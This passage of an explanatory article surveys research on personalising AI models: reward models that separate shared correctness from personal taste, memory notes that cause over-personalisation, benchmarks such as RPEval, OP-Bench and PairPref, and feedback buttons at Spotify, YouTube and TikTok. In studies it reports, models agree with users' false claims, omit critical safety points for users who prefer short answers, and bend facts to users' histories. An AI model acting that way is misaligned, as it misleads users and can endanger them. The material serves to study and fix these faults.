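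The framework rescales the two rewards separately, then adds them. In this example, the user likes anime, and two of the four plans include places that are closed that day. For simplicity, rescaling turns each reward into 1 or −1, and both count equally.

| Plan | Task reward | Preference reward | Plain sum | Sum after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museums, open | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anime, open | 1 | 10 | 11 | 2 |
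| Museums, closed | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Anime, closed | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

When the raw scores are added, the anime plan with closed venues easily beats the museum plan that works, only because preference is scored on a larger scale. After rescaling, the two plans tie. Correctness and preference now have equal weight, but a high preference score can still offset a plan's failure to work.

For the preference reward, the framework also keeps a running average and spread of each user's past rewards. A reward of 7 is high for someone whose rewards are usually near 5 but low for someone who is usually near 9. These personal baselines proved important on ETAPP, a benchmark for personal assistants. The table shows the scores when the researchers removed parts of the system. An AI judge scored personalisation and procedure out of 5, and the overall score also includes how proactive the assistant was.

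| Version | Personalisation | Procedure | Overall (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.23 | 3.84 | 0.771 |
| No task reward | 3.77 | 3.67 | 0.720 |
| No preference reward | 3.75 | 3.73 | 0.721 |
| Separate rewards, no personal baselines | 3.90 | 3.60 | 0.725 |
| Standard training method (GRPO) | 3.93 | 3.55 | 0.723 |
| No learned preference model | 4.00 | 3.88 | 0.760 |

Separating the rewards without personal baselines was hardly better than the standard method. Removing either reward lowered both personalisation and procedure, and removing the task reward hurt personalisation about as much as removing the preference reward. The two rewards therefore don't control separate qualities. The learned preference model added only about 0.01 to the overall score, since an AI judge also supplied part of the preference reward.

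In a blind comparison on 20 tasks, 15 human experts also rated the full system above three alternatives, with the largest advantage in relevance to the user. Neither test shows whether separate rewards prevent errors that users like. To test that, researchers would have to include plans that please the user but don't work, and count how often the trained assistant chose them.

### Telling taste from quality

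The shared and personal parts of a score can be told apart only if different people judge comparable outputs. Suppose Ana has only compared formal recipes that work with chatty ones that don't. In the earlier example, she scores the formal ones 6 points higher. This could mean that the temperature error lowers her score by 4 points and her formality weight is 1, or that the error has no effect and her weight is 3. If Ben compares two chatty recipes that differ only in temperature, his choices can be used to estimate how much the error lowers his score. If the estimate is 4 points and the error affects Ana equally, her weight must be 1.

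Chat logs rarely contain such comparable judgements. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which models how attentively users compare answers, assumes that users ask about similar topics. Where they don't, it suggests grouping them, for instance by separating doctoral students in chemistry from those in mathematics.

When people judge the same things, the data may show that they agree on very little. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analyses three annotators' ratings of systems that generate emotional text. The differences between systems were smaller than the differences between annotators in which systems they favoured, although they were much larger than the leftover random variation. The ratings therefore gave no good reason to expect other people to agree on which system was best.

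Like q(y) in the earlier formula, the shared score also includes any taste common to all the users, so it isn't a measure of correctness.

Repeated judgements also help to tell a divided population from an indifferent one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that asking the same people the same question again is enough to measure lasting disagreement. If everyone picks at random, a person's two answers match half the time. If half the people choose the first output 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, the two answers match 82% of the time. A "no preference" option shows how many people favour neither output.

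The repeats need to come from different occasions, or a passing reaction will look like a lasting taste. Arena links few votes to the same person, and most of those come from one sitting, so Fradkin and colleagues can't separate lasting tastes from passing ones. They assume in their simulations that all tastes last. If many don't, personalisation would be worth less than they estimate.

### New users

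For someone who has given no feedback, the shared score is usually the best available guess. In Fradkin and colleagues' simulations, ten choices from a user closed 29% of the gap between using the average person's tastes and knowing the user's own, and forty choices closed 58%.

Few people will complete 40 comparisons. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) instead ask a few well-chosen questions and infer the user's other preferences from how preferences correlate across people. For example, suppose half of all users want detailed explanations, and 80% of those like worked examples, compared with 30% of the rest. Before any questions, the chance that a new user likes worked examples is 55%. It rises to 80% if the user says they want detailed explanations and falls to 30% if they say they don't.

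A sample of the user's own writing can also replace judgements. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PersRM-R1*, trained a reward model to compare a reply with one or a few such samples and score how closely the styles match. The training examples included real texts by the same author, texts by other authors and AI imitations. The model was more accurate than others of similar size when tested on authors it had not seen in training. The main test included only five authors, however, and people don't always want replies in the style they write in, since someone who sends terse messages may still want a full explanation.

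To serve new users well, a company also needs feedback from many different people. Barreto and colleagues prove a limit on how far a reward model's error on new people can differ from its error in training. The limit depends mainly on this quantity, where m is the number of people and n is the number of judgements from each:

(variation within people / n + variation between people) / m

More judgements from the same people reduce only the first term. If the variation within people is nine times the variation between them, 1,000 judgements give a total of 0.109 (in units of the variation between people) when they come from ten people, 0.019 when they come from 100 and 0.010 when they come from 1,000. One judgement per person gives the lowest total, but it can't show anyone's lasting tastes. In this example, ten judgements from each of 100 people achieve most of the reduction and still include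 repeated judgements from each person.

### Whether correctness should be the same for everyone

When a user likes an output that contains an error, the error can look like a personal preference. Suppose a user always picks the quicker of two recipes, including one for home-canned beans with an unsafe processing time. The safe recipe has a shared score of 2 and the unsafe one has 0. Speed is 1 for the unsafe recipe and −1 for the safe one, and the user's weight for speed is 1.5. Adding the weighted speed to the shared score gives the unsafe recipe 1.5 and the safe one 0.5. The shared score ranks the recipes correctly and the user does like quick recipes, but the model still recommends the dangerous one.

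One remedy is to limit the personal part of the score to between −B and B, so that it can change the difference between two outputs' scores by at most 2B. An error that lowers the shared score by more than 2B will then lower an output's rank for every user, other things being equal. Here B would be 1.5, so the unsafe processing time would have to lower the shared score by more than 3 points. The pass-or-fail check described earlier has the same effect without having to balance the numbers.

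The votes that Fradkin and colleagues analysed suggest why such a limit matters. Accuracy had the largest effect on people's choices overall, but an estimated 16% of users gave it no weight. The estimates can be illustrated with two users who both like tables more than most people do (by one standard deviation), one of whom gives accuracy an average weight and the other none. They are offered a fully accurate recipe without a table and an otherwise identical one with a table but an accuracy of only 2 out of 10. The first user would pick the accurate recipe 72% of the time, while the second would pick the inaccurate one 72% of the time. The 16% is uncertain because it relies on an AI judge's accuracy scores and assumes that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. But a model that faithfully learned to give accuracy no weight for such users would stop protecting them from errors.

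Users may also reward agreement with their mistakes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examined invalid claims that users made about moral and interpersonal matters. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, they preferred the less agreeable answer more often, by 2 points. A preference for agreement learned from Chatbot Arena would therefore include a preference for having one's errors confirmed.

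Evidence is mixed on whether personalisation makes assistants less truthful. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that personalised assistants can answer factual questions to fit a user's history rather than the truth. But in one experiment in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), personalisation did not significantly change how often eight of nine models agreed with users' false beliefs. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) proposes a standard under which a model must stay factually accurate whatever preferences it receives.

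The main objection to a shared standard is that whether an answer is good depends partly on the person. Ordinary lasagne is safe for most people but not for someone with coeliac disease, so a check that ignored the user would approve a harmful recipe. Similarly, a rounded measurement may be precise enough for a tourist but mislead an engineer.

In these examples, though, the user's circumstances change the question, and the answer to the new question is still right or wrong for anyone in those circumstances. A profile should therefore be able to record that a user has coeliac disease, but her preferences shouldn't affect whether the system treats wheat as safe for her.

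The objection is stronger for answers that are partly right. When Fradkin and colleagues had a second AI judge rescore a sample of answers, it agreed with the first judge on 91% of those the first had rated highly accurate, but on only 46% of those in the middle of the scale. A strict rule about middling answers would often impose one judge's opinion on everyone. Users also care less about differences near the top of the scale. A typical user picks a perfect answer over one that scores 7 only 57% of the time, but picks a 7 over a 3 73% of the time. It therefore makes sense to apply the same standard for everyone when an error is clear, such as an unsafe processing time, and to use personal weights to determine how much simplification a user will accept.

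## Personal preferences applied where they do not belong

An assistant can learn a user's tastes correctly and still give her worse answers because of them. Suppose a vegetarian asks for a lasagne recipe for her brother, who loves beef, and the assistant suggests lentils because it remembers her diet. This is over-personalisation: using information about a user where it doesn't improve the answer or makes it worse.

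Over-personalisation can also start with an incorrect profile note, such as "vegan" for the earlier user who was only cooking for a vegan friend. Here the assistant has stored the temporary term c(u, t, y) as the lasting term a(u, y). The vegetarian's note is accurate, but a(u, y) holds only for a fixed request, so beef scores 5 points lower when the dinner is for her and no lower when it is for her brother.

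Feedback on such answers is easy to misread. If the vegetarian rejects the lentil lasagne, the system should not change its note about her diet. She mentioned her brother, so lentils would have been wrong for anyone who made that request. A system that misses this might conclude that she has started eating meat.

### How a remark ends up in a later answer

Assistants usually keep memories as text, outside the model's weights. A remark reaches a later answer in three steps:

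1. **Storing.** During or after a conversation, a language model writes short notes about the user. "Can you make it vegan?" may become "User is vegan".
2. **Retrieving.** When a new request arrives, software looks for notes whose meaning is close to it. Some assistants skip this step and use every note.
3. **Inserting.** The software pastes the notes into the prompt. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, write the model's full input as system prompt + memories + request.

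By the end, the model has only the note "User is vegan," with nothing about the friend or the evening. Retrieval doesn't filter out this mistaken note, because a note about diet is close in meaning to a request for pasta.

Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested how readily models turn a remark into a trait. A user asked for help with an ordinary task, such as organising a garage, and mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. Five models then wrote their own notes and recorded the remark in 78–100% of cases. In its note, GPT-6 Luna added an instruction to "use gentle, reassuring language".

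For four of the five models, later answers on unrelated topics left out a critical point 5 to 14 percentage points more often. Part of that increase came from having any earlier conversation in memory. Compared with the same conversation without the remark, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 8 points. The experiment is strong evidence that models store passing remarks as traits, but weaker evidence that these notes make later answers much worse.

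A preference that the user had stated had a larger effect. With the note "Prefers short, simple answers", the share of answers missing a critical point rose from 4–16% to 12–64%, depending on the model, and 78–96% of those answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Short answers can still be safe. When a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator out of the rain, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite included a safe distance from the house in a 23-word answer.

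AI models wrote and checked Cahyono's 100 scenarios, and no outside expert reviewed them. GPT-6 Luna played the user and described what it would do after reading an answer. Its plans were hardly worse with the preferences in memory than without them, but a person who knows less about carbon monoxide than GPT-6 Luna might make worse plans.

### Whether users prefer answers that use their memories

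*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which 87 people judged answers to their own queries. Each participant ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT account to produce a profile and a list of recent queries. They could edit the profile, and they added events from the past month. For each query, software retrieved nine memories. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then wrote one answer with the memories and one without.

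The researchers varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use the memories. In the conservative prompt, they allowed a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer. In the ordinary prompt, they asked the model to work in relevant memories naturally, and in the aggressive prompt, they told it to look for connections to the user's life. The table shows the 821 judgements that passed quality checks, with each model's results under the ordinary prompt.

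| Condition | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative prompt | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary prompt | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive prompt | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary prompt, GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| Ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

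If each prompt accounted for about a third of the judgements, gaps of three points could easily be chance, but the 15-point gap under aggressive prompting probably isn't. The differences between models are just as large. People preferred answers with memory from GPT and Claude but answers without memory from Gemini, so the average of 38.7% doesn't describe any of the three well.

These figures don't apply to everyday queries. For each participant, a language model ranked up to 100 candidate pairs and kept the 15 with the largest differences due to memory, so participants didn't rate cases where memory would have changed little.

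Two of the published examples suggest when memory helps. One user asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. A stored note mentioned the Spider-Man trilogy, so the answer with memory could propose a film a night, while the answer without it had to ask what "them" meant. The user slightly preferred the answer with memory. Another user asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The answer with memory suggested noon, when this user is most productive according to a stored note, but the user much preferred the answer without memory. The user gave no reason. The note was relevant and the preferred answer had a more detailed plan, so the objection may have had nothing to do with memory.

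Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

In a simple model of this noise, people pick the answer they really prefer with probability p each time, so two judgements match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8, which would make about one judgement in five a slip. Some people's preferences may instead have really changed, since a plan for tomorrow's presentation matters less three days later. Either way, a company that treats one thumbs-down on a personalised answer as a lasting preference would often be mistaken.

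### Predicting when memory will help

The same researchers trained a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. A language model first examined pairs of answers for which people's choices were known and proposed criteria that might explain those choices. In one run this produced 12 criteria, three of them about memory, such as whether the answer's assumptions about the user were justified. The procedure then scored each pair on the criteria and fitted a logistic formula to determine each criterion's weight.

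They tested the model on people whose judgements it had not trained on, using only the 291 pairs in which one answer was judged "much better". It was right 72.8% of the time. Always picking the answer written without memory would have been right 55.0% of the time, and GPT-5.2, judging with access to the memories, was right 58.1%.

Existing evaluators favoured personalised answers more than people did. People chose the answer with memory in 45% of these pairs, GPT-5.2 chose it in 67%, and Skywork, a standard reward model, chose it in 81%. Without the memories in its input, Skywork chose it in only 20%. A company that trained its assistant with such evaluators would reward it for mentioning the user's life more often than users want.

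*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes 72.8% as close to the 73.9% consistency of people's own clear judgements, but that comparison understates the room for improvement. By the formula above, if two judgements agree 73.9% of the time, each matches the person's real preference about 85% of the time, so a perfect predictor would score about 85%. Even a crude rule of always choosing the answer with memory for GPT and Claude and the one without for Gemini would have been right for about 64% of the pairs.

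Much of the model's success came from presentation. The features with the most weight were how many more headings the answer with memory had and how much longer it was. Removing the memory criteria lowered accuracy by about 6 points, to 67.0%. The direction of their effects still shows that people preferred the answer with memory when the notes were relevant to the query, and disliked answers that assumed more about them than the evidence supported.

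### True preferences, wrong requests

Benchmarks can separate misuse of memory from matters of presentation by deciding in advance whether a preference should count. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, which pairs a request with a stored preference that the assistant should ignore, use alongside general suggestions, or allow to determine the answer. For example, when someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep, the assistant should ignore the preference.

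They also sorted the faults that users would notice into five types. The examples here are invented, apart from the one about music.

| Error | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filter bubble | Suggests only what fits the preference when other things would suit too | An all-vegetarian party menu for guests who mostly eat meat |
| Redundant information | Mixes personal and general suggestions when the user needs one kind | Beef and lentil recipes for the brother |
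| Under-personalisation | Leaves out a preference that matters | Beef for the vegetarian's own dinner |
| Low feasibility | Suggests something impractical | Energetic music for falling asleep |
| Verbose generation | Repeats itself | A reminder of her diet in every paragraph |

When a preference was irrelevant, people recognised this 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small Qwen2.5-7B 6%, even though the prompt told them to consider whether each preference applied. The three larger models were right 82–96% of the time when the preference should determine the answer, so they erred mostly by using preferences that were irrelevant. When judging several preferences at once, people got all of them right 73% of the time and the models 2–6%.

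Feng, Gan and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The scores of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 fit that claim, but the smallest model had the lowest score.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests the same models with and without memory to measure how much memory adds to the problem. Its 1,700 questions cover irrelevance (bringing up a love of cooking when the user asks about web protocols), sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claims or invented memories) and repetition (giving nearly the same answer to different questions). Adding memory lowered scores by 26.2–61.1%. GPT-4o-mini fell from 83 out of 100 to 56 with simple retrieval and to 40 with MemU, a more elaborate system that summarises what it stores.

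The memory systems retrieved notes even for unrelated questions. The models then gave the notes more than twice as much attention per word as the question. Attention is the weight a piece of text has in determining the next word.

The size of the drop partly reflects how Hu and colleagues designed the test. A model without memory can't bring up irrelevant personal details, so it scores almost 100 on irrelevance. The repetition score also penalises similar answers, though a vegetarian who asks for many recipes would want some similarity.

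*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) makes a stricter comparison with more recent models. Each of its 1,227 pairs presents the same preference and request in two situations, and the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market, with either plenty of credit on her wristband or only enough for coffee from the urn.

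Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both situations when it picked from prepared replies. When it wrote its own answer, it told the user with little credit to skip the urn and visit another shop later. Across eight models, the written answers used the preference in both situations in 71–92% of pairs, and both answers were suitable in only 4–18%. A language model scored the answers, and the researchers left out pairs in which an answer hedged between two options.

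The same models did much better at choosing a reply than at writing one. They often had the information needed to set the preference aside but still applied it when writing. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a stored preference as a requirement before checking whether it applies.

### When a user's history changes the facts

A stored preference can also make an assistant get facts wrong. *When Personalization Misleads* counts an error as caused by personalisation only if the same model answers correctly without the user's history. Half of its benchmark's 1,000 questions need the history, and the other half have the same answer for everyone. Three small open models, given users' histories in four ways, answered only 9–40% of the factual questions correctly. With one of these methods, accuracy fell as the researchers included more of the history.

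They also simulated the effect on learning, using small models as pupils and larger models as teachers. The pupils asked about facts they didn't know, and those whose teachers had access to personal histories ended up 10.5% less accurate on average than the others. Real pupils might notice errors that the simulated ones missed, or check other sources.

The proposed remedy uses a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether the history is distorting a fact. If the risk is high, the method removes the history's effect on that activity. Otherwise, it makes a gentler adjustment. Factual accuracy rose to 58–85%, while accuracy on personal questions fell by at most 4 points. Because the method needs access to the model's internals, only the developer could apply it to a closed model.

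Cahyono's remedy for missing warnings needs only one extra call to the model. The model first sees the user's question and relevant facts, such as the attached garage, but not her preferences, and lists one to three things she must know. It then writes the answer in her preferred style and includes those points. In the hardest version of the test, the share of answers missing a critical point fell from 47% to 19% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 68% to 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Instructing the models never to leave out important information worked less well for four of the five models.

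This order of work follows the earlier distinction between circumstances and preferences. Circumstances can change the correct answer, while a preference for short answers affects only how the assistant should word it.

### The cost of leaving memory out

An assistant that used no memories would never over-personalise, but it might recommend peanuts to someone with an allergy. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of 50 invented people. For each preference, the study tested recall with a direct question ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?") and separately set a task where the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic.

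Even the best system acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16% when it had the whole conversation history in its prompt, and on 55% with Mem0, a system that extracts short facts from conversations. Good storage can therefore help a model use information as well as find it. Preferences related to health and therapy had the lowest rates, although failing to act on them can do the most harm.

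Lu and colleagues found that models used preferences far too often, but they put each preference in a short list in the prompt. Feng, Ma and Chersoni scattered theirs through long histories and mostly used an older model, which may explain why their results differ. An assistant can overuse a prominent note about coffee and also overlook an allergy mentioned in passing. Telling it to use memory less would help with the coffee but increase the danger from the allergy.

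### Choosing which memories to use

The earlier rule for interruptions also works for notes, except that the cost arises only when the note doesn't bear on the request. If p is the probability that it does, G the gain from using it then, and L the loss otherwise, the assistant should use the note when:

p > L / (G + L)

Suppose considering a user's allergy gains 99 points when the allergy matters and loses 1 point when it doesn't. The assistant should then consider it whenever the chance that it matters exceeds 1%. If using a taste for rhythmic music gains 1 point when it fits and loses 3 when it doesn't, the assistant should use it only when the chance that it fits exceeds 75%.

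Retrieval systems usually select notes about a user with a single similarity threshold, which doesn't measure whether a note is useful. Hannoon and colleagues tested seven models on requests where notes from one area of life should not affect another. Inserting only notes above a similarity threshold reduced the share of cases where they did from 56% to 24%. But the models then failed to use helpful notes in 71% of the cases that called for them, up from 23%.

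Sorting notes under headings such as "Health" and "Schedule", with the model free to add headings as needed, reduced leakage by about 9 percentage points on average. Failures to use helpful memories also fell slightly, to 21%. Almost half the test cases still showed leakage. Sorting barely affected sycophancy, which stayed at about 95%, perhaps because a belief filed under the right heading can still influence the answer.

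Sorting preferences by topic can't help much in the case of the vegetarian's brother, because her diet and his lasagne fall under the same topic. The classifiers that Lu and colleagues tried have the same limitation. They classified the preference as relevant in both situations for about 99% of pairs, because a taste in coffee, for example, is always on topic when someone asks about coffee.

### Reasoning about what the user meant

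An assistant can instead consider why the user phrased a request as she did. Feng, Gan and colleagues propose a method, RP-Reasoner, that lists several possible intentions and ranks them separately by how naturally someone with that intention would have written the request and by how plausible the intention is given the stored preferences. It then picks the intention with the best combined rank. For example, someone who wants energetic music is unlikely to ask for help sleeping, so such a request counts against using a stored preference for energetic music.

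On failures from a large commercial assistant, RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly in 73% of cases, compared with 48% for an ordinary prompt and 13% for a prompt that only reminded the model to check relevance. On RPEval, RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly in only 24% of cases, compared with 1% for the ordinary prompt.

Instructions can still help some models. When Lu and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to distinguish whether a preference was true from whether it applied, it used the preference in both answers for 54% of pairs, down from 71%. Both answers were suitable in 27% of pairs, up from 18%. But in the multiple-choice version, the same instruction made seven of the eight models use the preference less often when they should have used it.

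### Correcting and expiring memories

Letting users edit what an assistant remembers about them works best for fixing false notes. The woman who cooked for a vegan friend can delete "User is vegan" if she finds it. But an accurate note can still do harm when the assistant applies it to the wrong request. Participants in the memory-aware study could correct their profiles before anyone used them, yet they had no clear preference for the answers with memory.

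Users also have to notice a problem before they can edit a note, and most of the omissions Cahyono found were invisible to them. Cahyono recommends keeping the source of each note and making memories visible. A note that reads "asked for vegan pasta for a friend's visit" is easier to check than "vegan", and the assistant can also see that the request was for one evening.

Some designs try to keep temporary requests out of the user's profile. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant that saves "keep forty as my usual limit" to the profile but attaches "only sixty dollars tonight" to the current task. Each profile note has a validity period and a link to any note it replaces. *CarryOn* (2026) gives a household robot a similar rule. When updating its memory, the robot ignores "I don't want meat today" but keeps "always cook 2 eggs from now on".

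Both rules favour what users explicitly describe as lasting, which would exclude some of the most useful information. In one of Feng, Ma and Chersoni's examples, a peanut allergy comes up only in an email that the user wants the assistant to polish. A safer rule would store possible health needs even on weak evidence, mark them as unconfirmed, and have the assistant ask before suggesting a dish with peanuts.

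Expiry dates should likewise depend on what the note is about. The note "vegan tonight" should lapse by morning. If a taste has a 5% chance of changing each month, it has a 54% chance of being unchanged after a year, so the assistant should treat it as a guess by then. An allergy note should never lapse without the user's confirmation, because answering an unnecessary question about peanuts takes her a few seconds, while a missing warning could put her in hospital.

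## How to find out which kind of fault a complaint reports

An assistant may be able to correct an answer for everyone, edit one user's profile or change when it makes suggestions, but a complaint rarely shows which of these would help. To find out, the company can offer feedback buttons with different meanings, read the user's explanation, look at further reactions to the same output, and run experiments.

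### Buttons with a built-in scope

Spotify, the music service, lets listeners object to a song in more than one way, and their choice of button determines how broadly the objection applies. Spotify's *Experience a New Dimension of Music Discovery* explains that "Hide" removes a track from one playlist on all of a listener's devices. "Snooze", which the company began testing with paying users, keeps a track out of recommendations for 30 days. Hide suits a song that doesn't belong in a particular playlist, and Snooze suits one that the listener has heard too often.

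Another control, "Exclude from your taste profile", is for music that people play without wanting more of it, such as children's songs or white noise. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* traces the control to an engineer who found that sleep music made up more than 30% of their listening and was filling their weekly recommendations with sleepy piano. Spotify had treated a bedtime habit, c(u, t, y) in the earlier formula, as a lasting taste, a(u, y).

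Several systems at Spotify hold parts of a listener's taste profile, including recent plays, top artists and a numerical summary of their tastes. When a listener excludes a playlist, these systems ignore every play from it, past and future. Past plays matter because a year of nightly white noise could otherwise influence recommendations for months. A track from the playlist still counts if the listener plays it elsewhere, and Spotify doesn't assume the listener wants to exclude similar music.

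Most recommendation features draw on these shared systems, so one press affects search, radio and the weekly recommendations without changes to each feature. Lists such as "Recently Played" still use the unfiltered data, because they show what someone played, whether or not they liked it.

More than 20 million people have used the control, and on average they now get about 4% more music from recommendations than before. These people chose to use it, and the figure compares them with their own past, so other changes may have contributed.

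An assistant could offer similar buttons labelled "Not now" and "Not for me", but it would also need "This is incorrect", which a music service rarely needs. Even then, a button press records what the user wants done but may not show why. Someone might snooze a song they will never like because Snooze was the first option they noticed.

### How much one press should change

Buttons are poor evidence if users and the company disagree about their scope, as happened at YouTube. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports a 2022 audit of YouTube's controls, in which 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer's button to send YouTube one of four signals or, in the control group, nothing. Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations were too similar to videos the volunteer had rejected.

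| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

YouTube replied that viewers can block a video or channel, but that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, since doing so could create echo chambers. According to The Hill's *Dislike button has little impact on YouTube recommendations*, a spokeswoman added that the audit "doesn't take into account how our systems actually work".

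Much of this dispute is about how broadly to interpret a rejection. Someone who rejects a horror clip may dislike horror, dislike that channel, or not want horror just before bed. Mozilla counted every similar video as a failure, which fits only the first case. Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, which sets out the method, accepts that one rejection perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic. But YouTube offered viewers no other way to reject a topic, so Mozilla expected the existing buttons to do this.

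Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different result for "Not interested". In August 2022, two months after Mozilla stopped collecting data, they ran 139 simulated users. Each watched 40 videos on one political or religious topic, then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic by a single method. "Not interested" removed an average of 88% of the topic's videos from the homepage, and "Don't recommend channel" removed an average of 49%. Neither method significantly affected the recommendations shown beside a video.

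The simulated users repeatedly rejected the same topic and watched nothing else in the meantime. In Mozilla's audit, the 6,147 volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each, on any topic, and kept watching whatever they liked. One rejection is weak evidence of a lasting dislike, while 20 rejections on one topic are strong evidence, so a system that responds little to one and a lot to 20 may be behaving sensibly. Many viewers never reject that many videos, though. In a survey that accompanied the simulation, 44% of US adults who use YouTube didn't know that "Not interested" existed.

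In a more recent audit of TikTok, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared the "Not interested" button with skipping. They created accounts that watched cooking videos, then copied their viewing histories to new accounts to test different reactions from the same starting point. Cooking made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that marked it "Not interested". The last group watched each cooking video before marking it, so the button outweighed the viewing time.

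The effect often didn't last. When accounts that had been skipping cooking videos started watching them again, the topic returned in all five runs, compared with four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. Topics came back less often after "Not interested" than after skipping. A topic's return is welcome to someone who was merely tired of cooking videos, but harmful to someone who is trying to stop gambling and gives in once. "Not interested" doesn't distinguish the two because users can't specify how long it should apply.

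Skips are even harder to interpret. Li and colleagues describe users who quickly skip videos they usually enjoy, hoping for more variety. If the app then halves the number of videos it shows on that topic, as TikTok did for cooking, it treats a wish for variety as a loss of interest.

*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato et al., 2025) argues that researchers should also distinguish between items people don't want to be shown, items that merely fell short of their expectations, and harmful items. A low rating doesn't always mean that an item was unwanted, though many studies treat any rating below 3 out of 5 that way. Someone may give a dull film 2 out of 5 and happily try another by the same director. Watching a video to the end doesn't always mean that it was wanted, either. Someone may watch all of a car crash video and never want to see another, and on Kuaishou, a Chinese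 video app, people watched similar proportions of the videos they flagged and the videos they didn't.

De Toni and colleagues' method uses flags from users to make a recommender's filter stricter until the expected share of flagged videos falls below a chosen limit. It replaces the removed videos with ones the user has already watched without flagging. This reduces unwanted recommendations, but it doesn't identify why users flagged a video.

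### Asking the user why

A user who complains about a recipe usually knows whether it was wrong, came at a bad time or contained something she doesn't eat. Two questions would separate most cases: "Is something in it incorrect?" and "Would you have liked it at another time?" If she answers no to both, the recipe probably didn't suit her. Her answer to the first question still needs to be checked.

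Detailed questions take effort to answer. In *ELIXIR*, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021) give the example of Alice, who loves Brad Pitt and surprise endings but hates violence, and is recommended *Fight Club*. They expect that few users would fill in a tedious form to explain such preferences. Their system instead shows Alice films she has liked that led to the recommendation, and asks whether she likes or dislikes what each has in common with it. She can approve the similarity to *Seven Years in Tibet*, which also stars Pitt, and reject the similarity to *Pulp Fiction*, which is also violent, without having to name violence as the problem.

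In a study with 25 people, these comparisons improved film and book recommendations more than ratings of single items did. However, each participant spent about ten hours on 300 comparisons and 30 ordinary ratings in each subject. The method also assumes that the complaint is about taste. If Alice rejected *Fight Club* because her children were in the room, the comparisons would not show it.

Questions about the moment can be much shorter. *Exploring the Receptivity and Feasibility of Just-In-Time Support for Healthy Food Choices* (Winkens, Sonneveld and colleagues, 2026) tested an app that sent healthy-eating tips near food shops and at set times. After each tip, the app asked whether the user was open to it at that place and, separately, at that time. The 14 participants were most receptive at home and in supermarkets. A "no" to either question is not evidence against the tip itself, so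 the app can send the same tip at another place or time.

However, the people who answer may not be typical. Li and colleagues cite earlier research showing that only a small share of users give explicit feedback, so the feedback skews towards more expressive people. The kind of fault may also affect who answers. Someone who has found a mistake may want to point it out, while someone in a meeting will probably close the question as quickly as they closed the recipe. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

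| Fault | Share of complaints | Users who answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50% | 20% | 71% |
| Personally unsuitable | 30% | 10% | 21% |
| Ill-timed | 20% | 5% | 7% |

Judging by the answers, the company would think that bad timing causes 7% of complaints, when it causes 20%. Asking in the evening about a recipe that the user dismissed during a meeting would reduce this bias, though by then she may have forgotten it.

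### Comparing further reactions

A company can also compare the complaint with how other people react to the same output and how the same person reacts later. Kelley's model uses these comparisons, and Bayes' rule turns them into probabilities.

Suppose a company expects, from past cases, that 50% of complaints are about wrong outputs, 30% about personally unsuitable ones and 20% about ill-timed ones. Suppose also that another user would disapprove of a wrong output with probability 0.8, and of either other kind with probability 0.1. The user who complained would disapprove again at a later, different moment with probability 0.8 if the output was wrong or personally unsuitable, and 0.1 if it was ill-timed.

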